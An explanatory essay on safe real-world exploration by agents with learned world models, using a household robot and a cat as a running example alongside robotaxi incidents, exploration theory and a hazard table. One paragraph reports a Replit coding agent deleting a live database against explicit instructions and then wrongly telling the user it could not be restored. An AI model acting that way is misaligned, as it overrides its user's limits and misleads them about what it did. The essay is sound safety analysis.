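# Safety of agents that explore the real world with a learned world model

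## Agents that learn a model of the world and act on it

A world model is a learned predictor of what will happen next, given the current situation and an action. An agent, meaning any system that repeatedly acts on its surroundings, can use this predictor to compare possible actions before it acts. Yann LeCun, who founded the Paris company Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, said on a podcast that a world model enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions" (O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*). Some researchers also apply the term to networks that capture regularities internally but offer no separate function to query (Oh, 2026, *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*). The difference matters for safety because engineers can test a separate predictor by giving it a situation and an action, then comparing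 its prediction with what really happened.

### A robot, a room and a cat

Suppose a household robot carries cups from a kitchen counter to a table on the far side of the living room, and a cat lives in that room. The developers trained the robot's world model on recordings from many homes, which showed furniture, crockery and people but no animals. Such gaps are common. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, 2026) warns that the most important events, such as safety-critical failures, may never appear in a fixed training dataset.

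At any moment the room is in some *state*, which includes the position of every object, the speed of the cat and how full the cup is. The robot can't access the state directly. Its cameras and touch sensors give it *observations*, which cover only part of the state. The robot then takes an *action*, such as setting a wheel speed or a grip force, the state changes, and the robot receives new observations.

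Each step gets two scores. The *reward* measures progress on the task, here one point for each cup that arrives unspilled. The *safety cost* measures harm or rule-breaking, here one point for each contact with a person or an animal and one for each thing the robot breaks. Developers keep the two separate because, if they simply subtracted the cost from the reward, the robot could make up for injuring a cat by delivering enough cups.

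An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from reward, the usual aim is a policy that maximizes the expected sum $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$. Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, an agent that uses $\gamma = 0.997$, so a reward a thousand steps away counts for about 5% of an immediate one.

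The world model supplies the prediction for a single step:

$$p(s_{t+1}, r_t, c_t \mid s_t, a_t)$$

In words, this is the probability of each possible next state, reward and safety cost, given the present state and the chosen action. Any difference between the prediction and what would happen is *model error*. The output is a set of probabilities because the environment is partly random (the cat may go left or right). Lack of data about cats adds a separate *epistemic* uncertainty, which more experience could reduce.

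The robot never has the $s_t$ in the formula, so *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, writes the model in terms of an internal state $z_t = e(h_t)$. Here $h_t$ is the history of everything the agent has observed and done so far, and $e$ is a learned function that compresses this history into something small enough to compute with. What the internal state keeps depends on training. Two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a fact that determines whether an action is safe. Suppose the cat walks behind the sofa. Whether it is still there or has left by the door doesn't affect how soon the cup arrives, so a state trained mainly to predict deliveries may omit the cat. But the robot's next turn around the sofa may be dangerous if the cat is still there.

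### What the predictions are for

Wang and colleagues distinguish three uses of a world model, and a given error does its damage differently in each.

The most direct use of a world model is *planning*. A planner proposes candidate action sequences and runs each one through the model as a *rollout*, a sequence of predicted steps that each start from the one before. The *horizon* is the number of future steps the planner considers when choosing. The cup robot's planner might generate several hundred routes, roll each one out over the next ten seconds, discard those with too high a predicted safety cost and take the fastest of the rest. The robot keeps using the model as it works, so a bad prediction can spoil the next action. However, an engineer can log that prediction, and a corrected model takes effect as soon as someone installs it.

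In *training on imagined rollouts*, the developers use the model before deployment. A learning algorithm generates rollouts from the model and adjusts the policy until it earns more reward in them. The robot may then go to its new home with only the policy. The model's errors can still affect the robot's behavior, because the policy was trained on rollouts that contained them. If the model wrongly predicts that a sleeping cat will stay put like a cushion, the policy learns to pass close by. Without the model, the robot makes no predictions at run time that a monitor could check.

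A policy trained in a learned model can do well there and fail in the real environment. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes policies trained entirely inside a learned model of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs, then moved to the real game. Each policy was scored by the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. With the model's randomness turned almost off, the monsters in the model never fired, and the policy averaged 2,086 in the model but 193 in the real game, slightly below the 210 of a policy that acted at random. The method can work, since with more randomness the best policy averaged 918 in the model and 1,092 in the real game, well above the 750 that counts as solving the task. But of the five randomness settings tested, the two with the highest scores in the model had the two lowest in the real game, so a developer who chose by model score alone would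 have picked the policy that did worst in the real game.

A world model can also *judge other policies*. It simulates what a candidate policy would do, generates test situations or ranks behaviors, without issuing commands itself. According to Wang and colleagues, the value of such a test depends on whether the evaluator is sufficiently independent of the system under test and whether the simulated conditions cover the place where the system will work. If the cup robot's developers test a policy in the same model that trained it, and that model contains no animals, the policy will pass, but the test won't show how the robot behaves around cats.

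### Three faults that look alike from outside

Suppose the owner sees the robot roll over the cat's tail. The accident could have had at least three different causes.

The model had no animals in its data, so it may have wrongly predicted a clear path where an animal's tail lay, and the planner took that path.

The goal may have been wrong instead. If the developers had counted only contact with people as a safety cost, forgetting animals, the model could have predicted the contact with the cat's tail perfectly and the plan would still have had a safety cost of zero. More data about cats would not have prevented the contact, because the route would have received the same score even with a better model.

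The execution may instead have failed. In that case, the model predicted the contact, the safety cost included it, and the planner selected a stop, but the brake command reached the wheels a third of a second late.

Each fault needs its own repair (new training data, a new definition of the cost, or work on brakes and timing), so a team that misreads the accident will fix the wrong part. Wang and colleagues warn against blaming a collision on the predictive model when the model was adequate and the fault lay in the safety cost or in the step that turns plans into commands. They recommend tracing the chain from internal state to prediction, estimated cost, ranking of plans and action, and finding the first link that went wrong. For the cup robot, that means recording at least the predicted next states, the cost assigned to the chosen plan, the command sent and the motion measured. Without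 the first two, wrong predictions and a wrong goal look much the same in the record.

Their own list has more than three categories. It separates errors in the internal state (the summary no longer included the cat behind the sofa) from errors in the dynamics (the summary included the cat, but the model predicted its next move wrongly), though both produce wrong predictions. It also lists model exploitation separately, where an optimizer selects actions that look good only because the world model is wrong about them.

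Many wrong predictions are harmless. Wang and colleagues call an error *decision critical* if it changes a relation that matters for safety, such as which plans count as feasible or which plan comes out safest. The test is to hold the internal state and the candidate plans fixed, replace the model with a reference model, and see whether any of these relations changes. A model passes if it gets the color of the rug wrong in evening light, but fails if it predicts that the cat will lie still when the cat is about to cross the robot's path. The developers have no reference model for an animal that nobody recorded, so they may have to watch what a real cat does instead.

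### From 1943 to Dreamer 4

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* traces the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the physical world in their minds and try out actions on them first. According to Jürgen Schmidhuber's overview of the field, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), several engineers in the 1980s trained one neural network to predict the inputs of another, and in 1989 Nguyen and Widrow used the method to back up a model truck.

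Writers often credit Schmidhuber with introducing the term "world model" to machine learning in 1990. He used a recurrent network (one that carries information from step to step) to predict the environment and plan ahead, and a second network to act. In *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, Thrun, Möller and Linden (1990) also built what they called a world model from interaction with an unknown environment. They planned through a chain of copies of the model and tested the method on a robotics task and on balancing a pole. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture, also from 1990, combined real experience, model learning, planning and acting in a single loop.

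Ha and Schmidhuber revived the approach in 2018, and the main novelty was the toolkit, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). One network compressed each video frame into a few dozen numbers, a second predicted the next set of numbers, and a controller chose the actions. In a car-racing game, the controller had only 867 parameters, while the vision network had more than four million. The agent averaged 906 points, above the 900 that counts as solving the game. The two larger networks learned only from 10,000 runs of random driving.

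The Dreamer agents then learned mainly from imagined rollouts. The first, in *Dream to Control* (2019), started its rollouts from situations in its own past experience and continued them in a compact learned state. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reported that the third generation used one algorithm with fixed settings on more than 150 tasks and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch. That agent learned by playing, whereas Dreamer 4 collected diamonds, a task of more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without playing during training. Its world model learned from 2,500 hours of recorded human play and, according to an updated edition of the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), was accurate enough to train the policy with no real experience mixed in.

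### Robots and cars in late 2026

Companies now use world models in all three ways, though mostly away from the public. In February, the robotaxi operator Waymo (2026) introduced a model that runs on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and generates camera and lidar (laser-ranging) data for simulated driving. A spokeswoman told TTNews that it lets the company explore situations its fleet never observed. World Labs, a San Francisco startup, bought the simulation company SceniX in July to build virtual copies of real tasks for training and testing robots. The robot maker 1X (2026) has gone further by using a world model as the policy of its home robot NEO. The model generates a video of the task, and a second network turns the video into motor commands. In January this took about 11 seconds per rollout, according to TestingCatalog's *1X unveils 1XWM world model for NEO robot platform*. Humanoid Guide's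 *1X World Model* reports that the company concedes some of these videos look plausible but break real constraints of depth, contact or geometry. NEO is on sale for $20,000, but in October the Russian magazine Компьютерра reported in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) that a human operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controls it.

### Why developers want exploration outside the simulator

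*Exploration* means taking actions partly in order to learn what they do. Random actions are enough in simple tasks, such as the car-racing game. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that in harder environments, an agent can reach some parts of the world only after it has learned how to get there, so it has to repeatedly collect data and retrain the model and the policy.

It could do all this in a simulator if the simulator contained what the agent needs to learn. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes what laboratory demonstrations tend to miss: objects shift, clutter accumulates, the light changes, and physical contact varies slightly each time. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* makes a stronger claim, that the diversity of physical experience in the training data limits how well any system can handle new situations, and that a model must keep adapting where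 it works because physical systems keep changing. The paper assumes this limit and does not test it, but the cup robot illustrates the point, since more practice in a simulator without animals will not teach it about cats.

The objections to letting agents explore the real world are mostly about cost and danger. Oh calls real-world interaction costly, slow or unsafe in many practical settings, and Hafner and colleagues cite the danger of running a partly trained robot as a reason to learn from recordings. Dreamer 4 is good evidence that recordings can suffice where thousands of hours of them exist and the rules never change, as in Minecraft. A particular private living room probably doesn't meet these conditions, so somebody has to gather the missing experience there.

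How the agent gathers data matters a great deal. Ha and Schmidhuber suggested rewarding an agent for reaching situations that its world model predicts badly, since new data from there may improve the model most. AIhub's *Plan2Explore* (2020) describes a later method of the same name that uses the world model to look ahead for situations it expects to be novel, and contrasts it with earlier agents, which could only return to situations that had already proved novel. Both methods are sensible ways to learn quickly. But in the cup robot's living room, the model predicts the cat worst, so a bonus for poor predictions would be largest right beside it, and the robot could keep collecting that bonus by approaching, blocking or nudging the cat.

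## Which trials in a real environment can do irreversible harm

Before the developers let the cup robot try new actions in a real home, they need to list what it could damage there and which damage nobody could repair. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) includes *safe exploration* among its five practical research problems. The problem is how to keep an agent's exploratory actions from doing harm, possibly permanent, that outweighs what the agent learns from them. The paper's example is a cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but should never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

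Exploration is risky because the agent takes actions whose consequences it doesn't yet understand well. In an Atari game the worst result is a lower score, but a robot helicopter can crash into the ground. Common exploration methods don't account for this difference. An "epsilon-greedy" agent picks a random action on some fraction of its steps, and an "R-max" agent treats untried actions as if they would earn a high reward. Amodei and colleagues suspect that more sophisticated methods, which follow one exploratory plan over many steps, could do even more harm than random actions. In the living room, for example, a random jerk of the cup robot's wheels beside the cat lasts only a moment, but a robot that plans to learn how the cat moves could keep following it, even behind the sofa.

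Engineers can sometimes prevent irreversible harm with hand-written rules. For example, a helicopter's programmers can override its policy with a fixed climbing maneuver whenever it gets too close to the ground. According to Amodei and colleagues, this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. Many more things can go wrong in a living room, so the designers also need a general idea of what makes a mistake permanent.

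### Environments where the agent can recover from anything

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids this problem, usually by assuming *ergodicity*, which means that from every state the agent can reach every other state with probability 1 if it follows a suitable policy. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that such an environment contains no real danger, because the agent can recover from every mistake. Spilling tea roughly fits the assumption because mopping the floor restores the room, but killing a cat violates it because no later action can bring the cat back.

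Theorists rely on the assumption because they judge a learning algorithm by its *regret*, which is the reward that a reference policy would have collected minus the reward that the agent did collect. An algorithm counts as good if its average regret per step goes to zero as the number of steps $T$ grows. If a mistake reduces the agent's reward by a total of $C$ before the agent recovers, it adds $C/T$ to the average, which vanishes in the long run. But if a mistake reduces the reward by $c$ on every later step, the total loss is about $cT$ and the average stays near $c$, however well the agent behaves afterwards.

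*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) states that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that the agent can recover from any error. Its algorithms rely on this assumption when they try every possible behavior. A car crash violates the assumption because no amount of good driving afterward can make up for it.

The assumption that an agent can recover from its mistakes can be easy to miss. Experimenters make it when they return the agent to its starting position after each episode, or let a robot practice on a floor with nothing breakable in it. Plaut and colleagues describe a subtler form, in which the theorist compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current state. A robot that wrecks itself then counts as performing perfectly afterward, because no policy could earn more reward with a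 wrecked robot.

### Heaven or Hell

Without the assumption that every mistake is recoverable, the agent can't be guaranteed to perform well unless something else takes that assumption's place. Plaut and colleagues show this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing it has observed indicates which is which.

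Say each step gives a reward of 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell, and the agent picks the first action with probability $q$. Its expected reward per step is $q$ if the first action leads to Heaven and $1-q$ if it leads to Hell. One of these is at most 1/2, so no rule for choosing can guarantee more than half of the best possible reward. More experience doesn't help, because the agent makes the choice only once.

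Plaut and colleagues sort the ways around this problem into three kinds of assumption: that every error is recoverable, that the agent has prior knowledge of the danger, or that it can get outside help, for instance by asking a mentor. A hazard list is a form of prior knowledge, which is often easy to supply. Amodei and colleagues note that someone who wants to learn about tigers could buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs very little knowledge of tigers to see that the book is safer.

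### Why an agent that must become optimal everywhere tries everything

An agent trapped in a permanently bad state, called "Hell", can still do the best that is possible there. Cohen and colleagues proved that it is not safer to require only that an agent do the best it can in whatever state it ends up in.

In their setting, an *environment* is any rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far and the agent's latest action. They consider every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, including environments with traps and environments that change over time. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and nobody resets the agent. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, after the history $h_{<t}$, is

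$$V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\middle|\, h_{<t}\right], \qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k .$$

This is a weighted average of future reward, with the discount $\gamma_k$ setting the weight of step $k$. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1. The best value any policy can achieve from the same history is $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if the gap $V^*_\nu - V^\pi_\nu$ goes to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment. For the *weak* version, the gap only has to go to zero on average over time.

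The theorem's one assumption about the agent's real environment is that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this "No Heaven". A real home almost certainly satisfies it, since even a very good robot will sometimes drop a cup.

The first half of the proof shows that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose the robot turns sharply into the sofa ten times and then never again, although it keeps getting the chance. A second environment could be identical to the real one until the eleventh sharp turn and give the maximum reward forever after it. This environment is bizarre, but a program could calculate it, so the agent must become optimal there too. A robot that never makes the eleventh turn has exactly the same experience in both environments. In the second, it could always achieve a value of 1 by making the turn, but its own value stays below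 1 and never converges to the optimum, which contradicts the guarantee. So the robot must make the eleventh turn and, by the same argument, the twelfth, and so on without end. Cohen and colleagues extend this from single actions to action sequences of any length.

Let $E$ be any event that some action sequence causes with probability at least $\varepsilon$ whenever the agent starts it from some recognizable, recurring situation. The agent tries that sequence infinitely often. The probability that $E$ still hasn't happened after $n$ separate tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero.

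For a strongly optimal agent, every event $E$ either happens or becomes *inaccessible*, with probability 1. Inaccessible means that from some point on, the agent has no recognizable opportunities to cause $E$ with even a small fixed probability. The result for a weakly optimal agent is slightly weaker, since the opportunities may continue but become too rare to make up a fixed share of its time.

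The paper's title comes from taking $E$ to be the destruction of the agent. If destruction becomes inaccessible instead, Cohen and colleagues call the agent *incapacitated*, because an agent that can act freely in the real world can normally find some way to destroy itself. They compare this with mental hospitals, where staff know that a patient could use even a pen for self-destruction. They deliberately do not fix a definition of "destroyed". It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes, and the proof works either way.

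The theorem holds for any event $E$, so it applies to events in the agent's surroundings as well as to events that happen to the agent. For example, if $E$ is the event that the robot kills the cat, then the robot either eventually kills the cat or loses every real opportunity to do so, perhaps because the owner locks the robot in a cupboard or the cat dies of old age.

### Agents with more modest aims

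No manufacturer promises that a household robot will become optimal in every computable environment, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to the cup robot. It also concerns infinite time and doesn't specify when the harm would occur. Cohen and colleagues write that their results apply to any agent that acts, observes the payoff and can't exclude any computable environment in advance. That claim is broader than what they prove, and their own paper includes a counterexample in AIXI, an idealized agent. AIXI considers all computable environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, but it is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring.

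They illustrate this with a simplified agent that has two actions. The safe action always pays 1/2. The uncertain action pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or it pays 0 forever. At first the agent gives "0 forever" a probability of 1/2 and "1 from the very first step" a probability of 1/4. With a discount factor of 0.9, a single try at the start has an expected value of

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875,$$

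which beats the 0.5 it would get by never trying. But suppose the agent tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability of "0 forever" rises to 102/103, and another try is worth at most about 0.455. The agent gives up for good. If the uncertain action starts to pay at step 5,000, it will never find out.

That sacrifice is reasonable in a dangerous environment, as Cohen and colleagues also say, but it doesn't make the agent safe. The agent stops exploring because further trials no longer look worth the reward it would give up, and by then it may already have done irreversible harm. If nobody told it that injuring a cat is bad, the risk of injuring one doesn't affect when it stops.

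The mechanism behind the theorem also applies to some agents the theorem doesn't cover. For example, an epsilon-greedy robot might pick at random among ten actions on 10% of its steps. Each action then has at least a 1% chance at every step, whatever the robot's policy, and any particular sequence of three actions has at least a one-in-a-million chance. At ten choices a second, the robot would make a million choices in about 28 hours. Although it isn't optimal in general environments, it eventually tries every short sequence, including the harmful ones.

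So in practice, the demand for optimality matters less than whether the agent ever stops exploring and whether anything prevents it from taking dangerous actions while it explores. Safety constraints can prevent those actions, and in Cohen and colleagues' own proposal a mentor does the exploring.

### How small risks add up

Real exploration lasts for a finite number of trials, so its risk can be a number rather than a certainty. If each trial does harm with probability $p$, and the trials are independent, the chance of at least one harm in $n$ trials is

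$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

With $p$ = 0.1%, the chance of at least one harmful trial is about 9.5% after 100 trials, 50% after 693 and 99.3% after 5,000. A hundred trials without harm are weak evidence of safety, because a robot with this level of risk would complete them without harm about 90% of the time. To keep the total risk at 1% over 5,000 trials, the developers would need to reduce the risk per trial to about one in 500,000.

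The total risk is much lower if the risk per trial, $p$, falls fast enough. If $p$ starts at 0.1% and halves after every trial, the total can't exceed 0.2%, however long the robot continues. Whether a real robot's risk falls like this depends on whether it learns from harmless trials and near misses, since it may have no chance to learn from an accident that does irreversible harm.

The trials are also probably not independent. Robots with the same software make the same mistakes, and one robot in one home meets the same cat every day. When errors are correlated, accidents come in clusters, so the chance of at least one is lower than the formula gives, but the expected number stays the same (five in 5,000 trials at 0.1%). On May 18, 2026, for example, seven Waymo cars entered freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area.

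### Harm to people, animals and property

The best records of harm come from robotaxis. The robotaxis described below were in ordinary service and were not trying actions in order to learn, so these cases are evidence about the effects of errors in a released system rather than about exploration. Different faults can look the same from outside, so it also matters whether anyone established that a faulty prediction caused the harm in each case.

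On the night of October 2, 2023, an empty robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from an outside investigation that Cruise commissioned and partly redacted. The robotaxi was waiting at a red light next to a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars accelerated toward the crosswalk on the far side. The pedestrian stepped into that crosswalk against the signal 7.9 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. During the 2.6 seconds she was in the robotaxi's lane, the car sped up from 5.5 to about 13.5 mph because its learned predictor indicated that she would be gone before it arrived.

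She did leave the lane, but oncoming traffic stopped her in front of the Nissan. The robotaxi's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were now consistent with a collision, but its software didn't account for that possibility. The Nissan struck her at 21.7 mph. The robotaxi then lost track of her. She entered its lane about 21.5 feet ahead, 0.78 seconds before impact, when immediate braking would still have avoided hitting her. It sent the brake command half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph, and its front wheel ran over her.

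The robotaxi stopped with the pedestrian underneath. Its collision detector had wrongly registered a side impact, and after about a twentieth of a second the car started to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, until wheel slip triggered a gradual stop. Remote assistance staff connected when the car was already moving. She survived with severe injuries.

Outside investigators listed the car's failure to anticipate that the pedestrian might come back into its lane as a contributing factor in the first impact. The car had sped up because it predicted that she would clear the lane, which was correct in a narrow sense, since she did. The larger problem was that the software apparently had no way to represent a collision between two other road users, as *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) explains. The dragging had a different cause.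 The car had wrongly registered a side impact and no trapped pedestrian, and Cruise had programmed it to pull over after a side impact. Koopman argues that a short wait for remote assistance would have been justified, and such a wait would have helped regardless of what the car predicted.

On October 27, 2025, a Waymo car ran over and killed KitKat, a well-known shop cat in San Francisco's Mission District. Waymo first said that the cat had "darted" under the car as it was pulling away. Mission Local (2025) later reported that security video showed the cat under the stopped car for about 25 seconds. A woman crouched by the front wheel to lure it out, and the car drove off within seconds of her backing away. In The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025), a company spokeswoman confirmed that the cars have no sensors underneath and added that human drivers can't see the road below them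 either.

Nobody has established that the car's prediction was faulty in this case. The roboticist Missy Cummings told Mission Local that these cars lack "object permanence", so their computation no longer includes whatever goes under the car. If she is right, the fault was in the internal state, as with the cup robot whose summary omits the cat behind the sofa. A law professor quoted by The New York Times suggested instead that the car probably couldn't tell that a crouching woman might signal a problem. Both are outside experts' judgments. Waymo hadn't answered Mission Local's request to see the onboard video, which might have helped to decide between them.

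On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo wrote in its filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The Next Web (2026) reported that this happened in San Antonio and that no one was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim measure, stopped driving in places and weather where faster roads were more likely to flood.

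The filing rules out the possibility that the car failed to detect the water at all. It does not show whether the software predicted that the car would get through or predicted trouble but gave it too little weight, and Waymo left the field for the cause blank.

**Closed freeway lanes.** Another filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 3,871 vehicles. It describes six events in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix, as well as the seven cars in the Bay Area on May 18. Waymo wrote that in the May events the software had wrongly prioritized avoiding other hazards, had not recognized the construction zone, or both. A July 2026 column on the Chinese news site DoNews points out that these are different faults, since missing a sign is a perception problem and seeing the danger but ranking it too low is a planning problem. Either can occur even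 when the car correctly predicts what will happen next, so the filing doesn't establish that prediction failed.

Waymo updated the software in June and resumed freeway driving, but the problem recurred. California's motor vehicle department restricted the company's freeway driving on November 11, after three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 and another incident involved highway patrol vehicles. The department noted that the pattern had continued despite the earlier corrections, as reported in Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), and Waymo paused freeway rides in its other markets. Later that month the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because of problems with closed freeway lanes and failures to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On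 The Same Day*. The closed lanes had workers and equipment in them, so a harmless outcome on one night was partly luck.

An agent can also damage property by deleting data, and whether the deletion is irreversible depends mostly on whether someone has kept a usable copy. In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he did. Its prediction about recovery was wrong, but his account doesn't establish what it had predicted before it ran the command.

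### How this compares with human drivers

Such cases are a poor guide to how often harm occurs. Waymo announced in September 2026 that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers would have been, a difference of 841 crashes (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). That works out to about 185 injury-causing crashes for Waymo, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers over the same distance.

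A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, also found a lower crash rate. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco.

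This is strong evidence that a company can put a machine with learned components among the public and reduce injuries overall, despite the accidents described above. But an average over millions of miles can hide a specific weakness. A count of injury crashes doesn't include a car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anyone, and probably doesn't include a cat killed by a car. The figures also describe a system after years of development, in the places where it is allowed to drive. They provide little evidence about the safety of an agent that is still trying things out in somebody's living room, and the gap between Phoenix and San Francisco is a reason not to assume that a good record in one place will carry over to another.

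### A hazard list for the cup robot

The developers can make the list by walking through the home and asking, for each action the robot might try, who or what it could harm, how badly, and what would repair the harm. Some of the entries below come from Amodei and colleagues' examples (the outlet, the vase, water near electronics, and a robot that washes a pet because it has never seen one), and some come from the incidents above.

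| What the robot might try | What could happen | What would put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying a full cup faster | Tea on the floor | A mop |
| Cutting the corner by the shelf | A broken vase | Money, unless it was an heirloom |
| Setting a cup down beside a laptop | Water in the laptop and lost files | A new laptop, and a backup if one exists |
| Wiping an object it can't identify | A cat covered in detergent | Rinsing, perhaps a vet |
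| Wiping along the wall with a wet cloth | Water in an outlet, then a shock or a fire | Nothing, if someone dies |
| Carrying hot tea past a small child | A scald | Treatment, but scars may remain |
| Waiting in a dark hallway | Someone trips and breaks a hip | Surgery, with no certainty of full recovery |
| Opening the front door to find a shorter route | The cat gets out and a car hits it | Nothing, if the cat dies |
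| Driving off when the cat was last seen near the wheels | A crushed cat | A vet for some injuries, nothing for death |
| Moving again after an unexplained bump | It drags whoever is underneath | Treatment for some injuries, nothing for death |

Even a gentle action can do severe harm. Setting a cup down is about the gentlest thing this robot does, but a spill onto a laptop without a backup can destroy years of photographs. Some harms also need two steps that are harmless separately. Amodei and colleagues suggest that a cleaning robot should keep its water bucket out of rooms with delicate electronic equipment, whether or not it plans to use the water there. The harm from the open front door is harder to detect, because the cat may not reach the road until several minutes after the robot has delivered its cup.

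The answers also depend on the household. Developers can drop the scald from the table for a home without children, and should probably move the dark hallway to the top for a home where someone uses a walking frame. They can't fill in the last column until someone asks the people who live there.

For every row where the answer is "nothing", the developers need to estimate the risk per trial and the number of trials. Suppose, for illustration, that each time the robot passes close to the cat it has a one-in-100,000 chance of killing it, and that it makes 20 such passes a day. Over a year, the robot would make 7,300 passes and have a 7% chance of killing the cat. If the company sells the robot to a thousand such homes, it should expect the robots to kill about 70 cats in the first year.

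## How errors in the model lead to outcomes people do not want

If the cup robot kills the cat on one pass in 100,000, the accident may look like bad luck, but on that pass something in the robot's computations was probably wrong. Wang and colleagues describe the path from such an error to the harm as a chain:

$$\text{source of risk}\to\text{internal state}\to\text{prediction}\to\text{estimated cost}\to\text{rank of the plan}\to\text{action}\to\text{harm}\to\text{later data}$$

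A source of risk, such as missing data, puts an error into the robot's internal state. Each later step passes the error on, including into the later data, which are everything the robot afterward observes, remembers or learns from. The error causes harm when it makes a plan's cost wrong and so changes the ranking, because the robot then carries out a different plan.

Suppose the cat is asleep behind the sofa. The recordings contained no animals, so the internal state represents the cat only as a soft object on the floor, and the model predicts that the robot can brush past it. The estimated number of contacts on the short route is 0 when it should be 0.2. This error moves the route from eighth place to first, so the robot takes it and a wheel runs over the cat's tail.

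The first fault can also occur partway along the chain, as when the developers forget to include animals in the safety cost. Wang and colleagues treat every link after the first faulty one as propagation, so that a single gap in the data counts as one fault rather than four.

The last link matters because developers often retrain the model on what happened. Suppose the planner proposes to drive straight on, an emergency brake overrides it, and the cat wakes up and walks away. If the log pairs the *proposed* action with the result, the next model will learn that cats get out of the way when a robot drives at them. The log needs to record the action the wheels carried out, unless the developers want a model of the planner and the brake together. Wang and colleagues derive this from how such data arise. The experiment they cite was about training a policy in simulation, so nobody has yet shown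 a robot becoming more dangerous in this way. Retraining can also make a model wrong about something it used to predict correctly.

The evidence for the full chain from model error to unwanted outcome is patchy. Experiments, mostly in simulation, support many of the individual steps, but studies of real systems often report an anomaly without the intermediate records needed to tell which step failed first.

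### Where wrong predictions come from

**Gaps in the training data.** A dataset can show a living room thousands of times and still contain few examples of what a particular action does there. If careful human operators steered the robots in the recordings, nobody drove fast past a table with a hanging tablecloth. The planner will still compare routes that pass the table at speed, and the model has to extrapolate to predict what happens. So the planner itself takes the robot into situations unlike the training data, even in a home that never changes. Changes to the home, such as a newly waxed floor, can do the same. The studies that Wang and colleagues review show both effects in benchmark tasks, but they don't measure how often a dataset misses a rare hazard.

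**Errors that grow over a rollout.** Each step of a rollout starts from the previous prediction, so it inherits that prediction's error. Suppose the model misplaces the robot by 1 mm at each step, and each step also enlarges the existing error by 10%. After $n$ steps the error is

$$1 + 1.1 + 1.1^2 + \dots + 1.1^{\,n-1} = 10\,(1.1^n - 1)\ \text{mm}.$$

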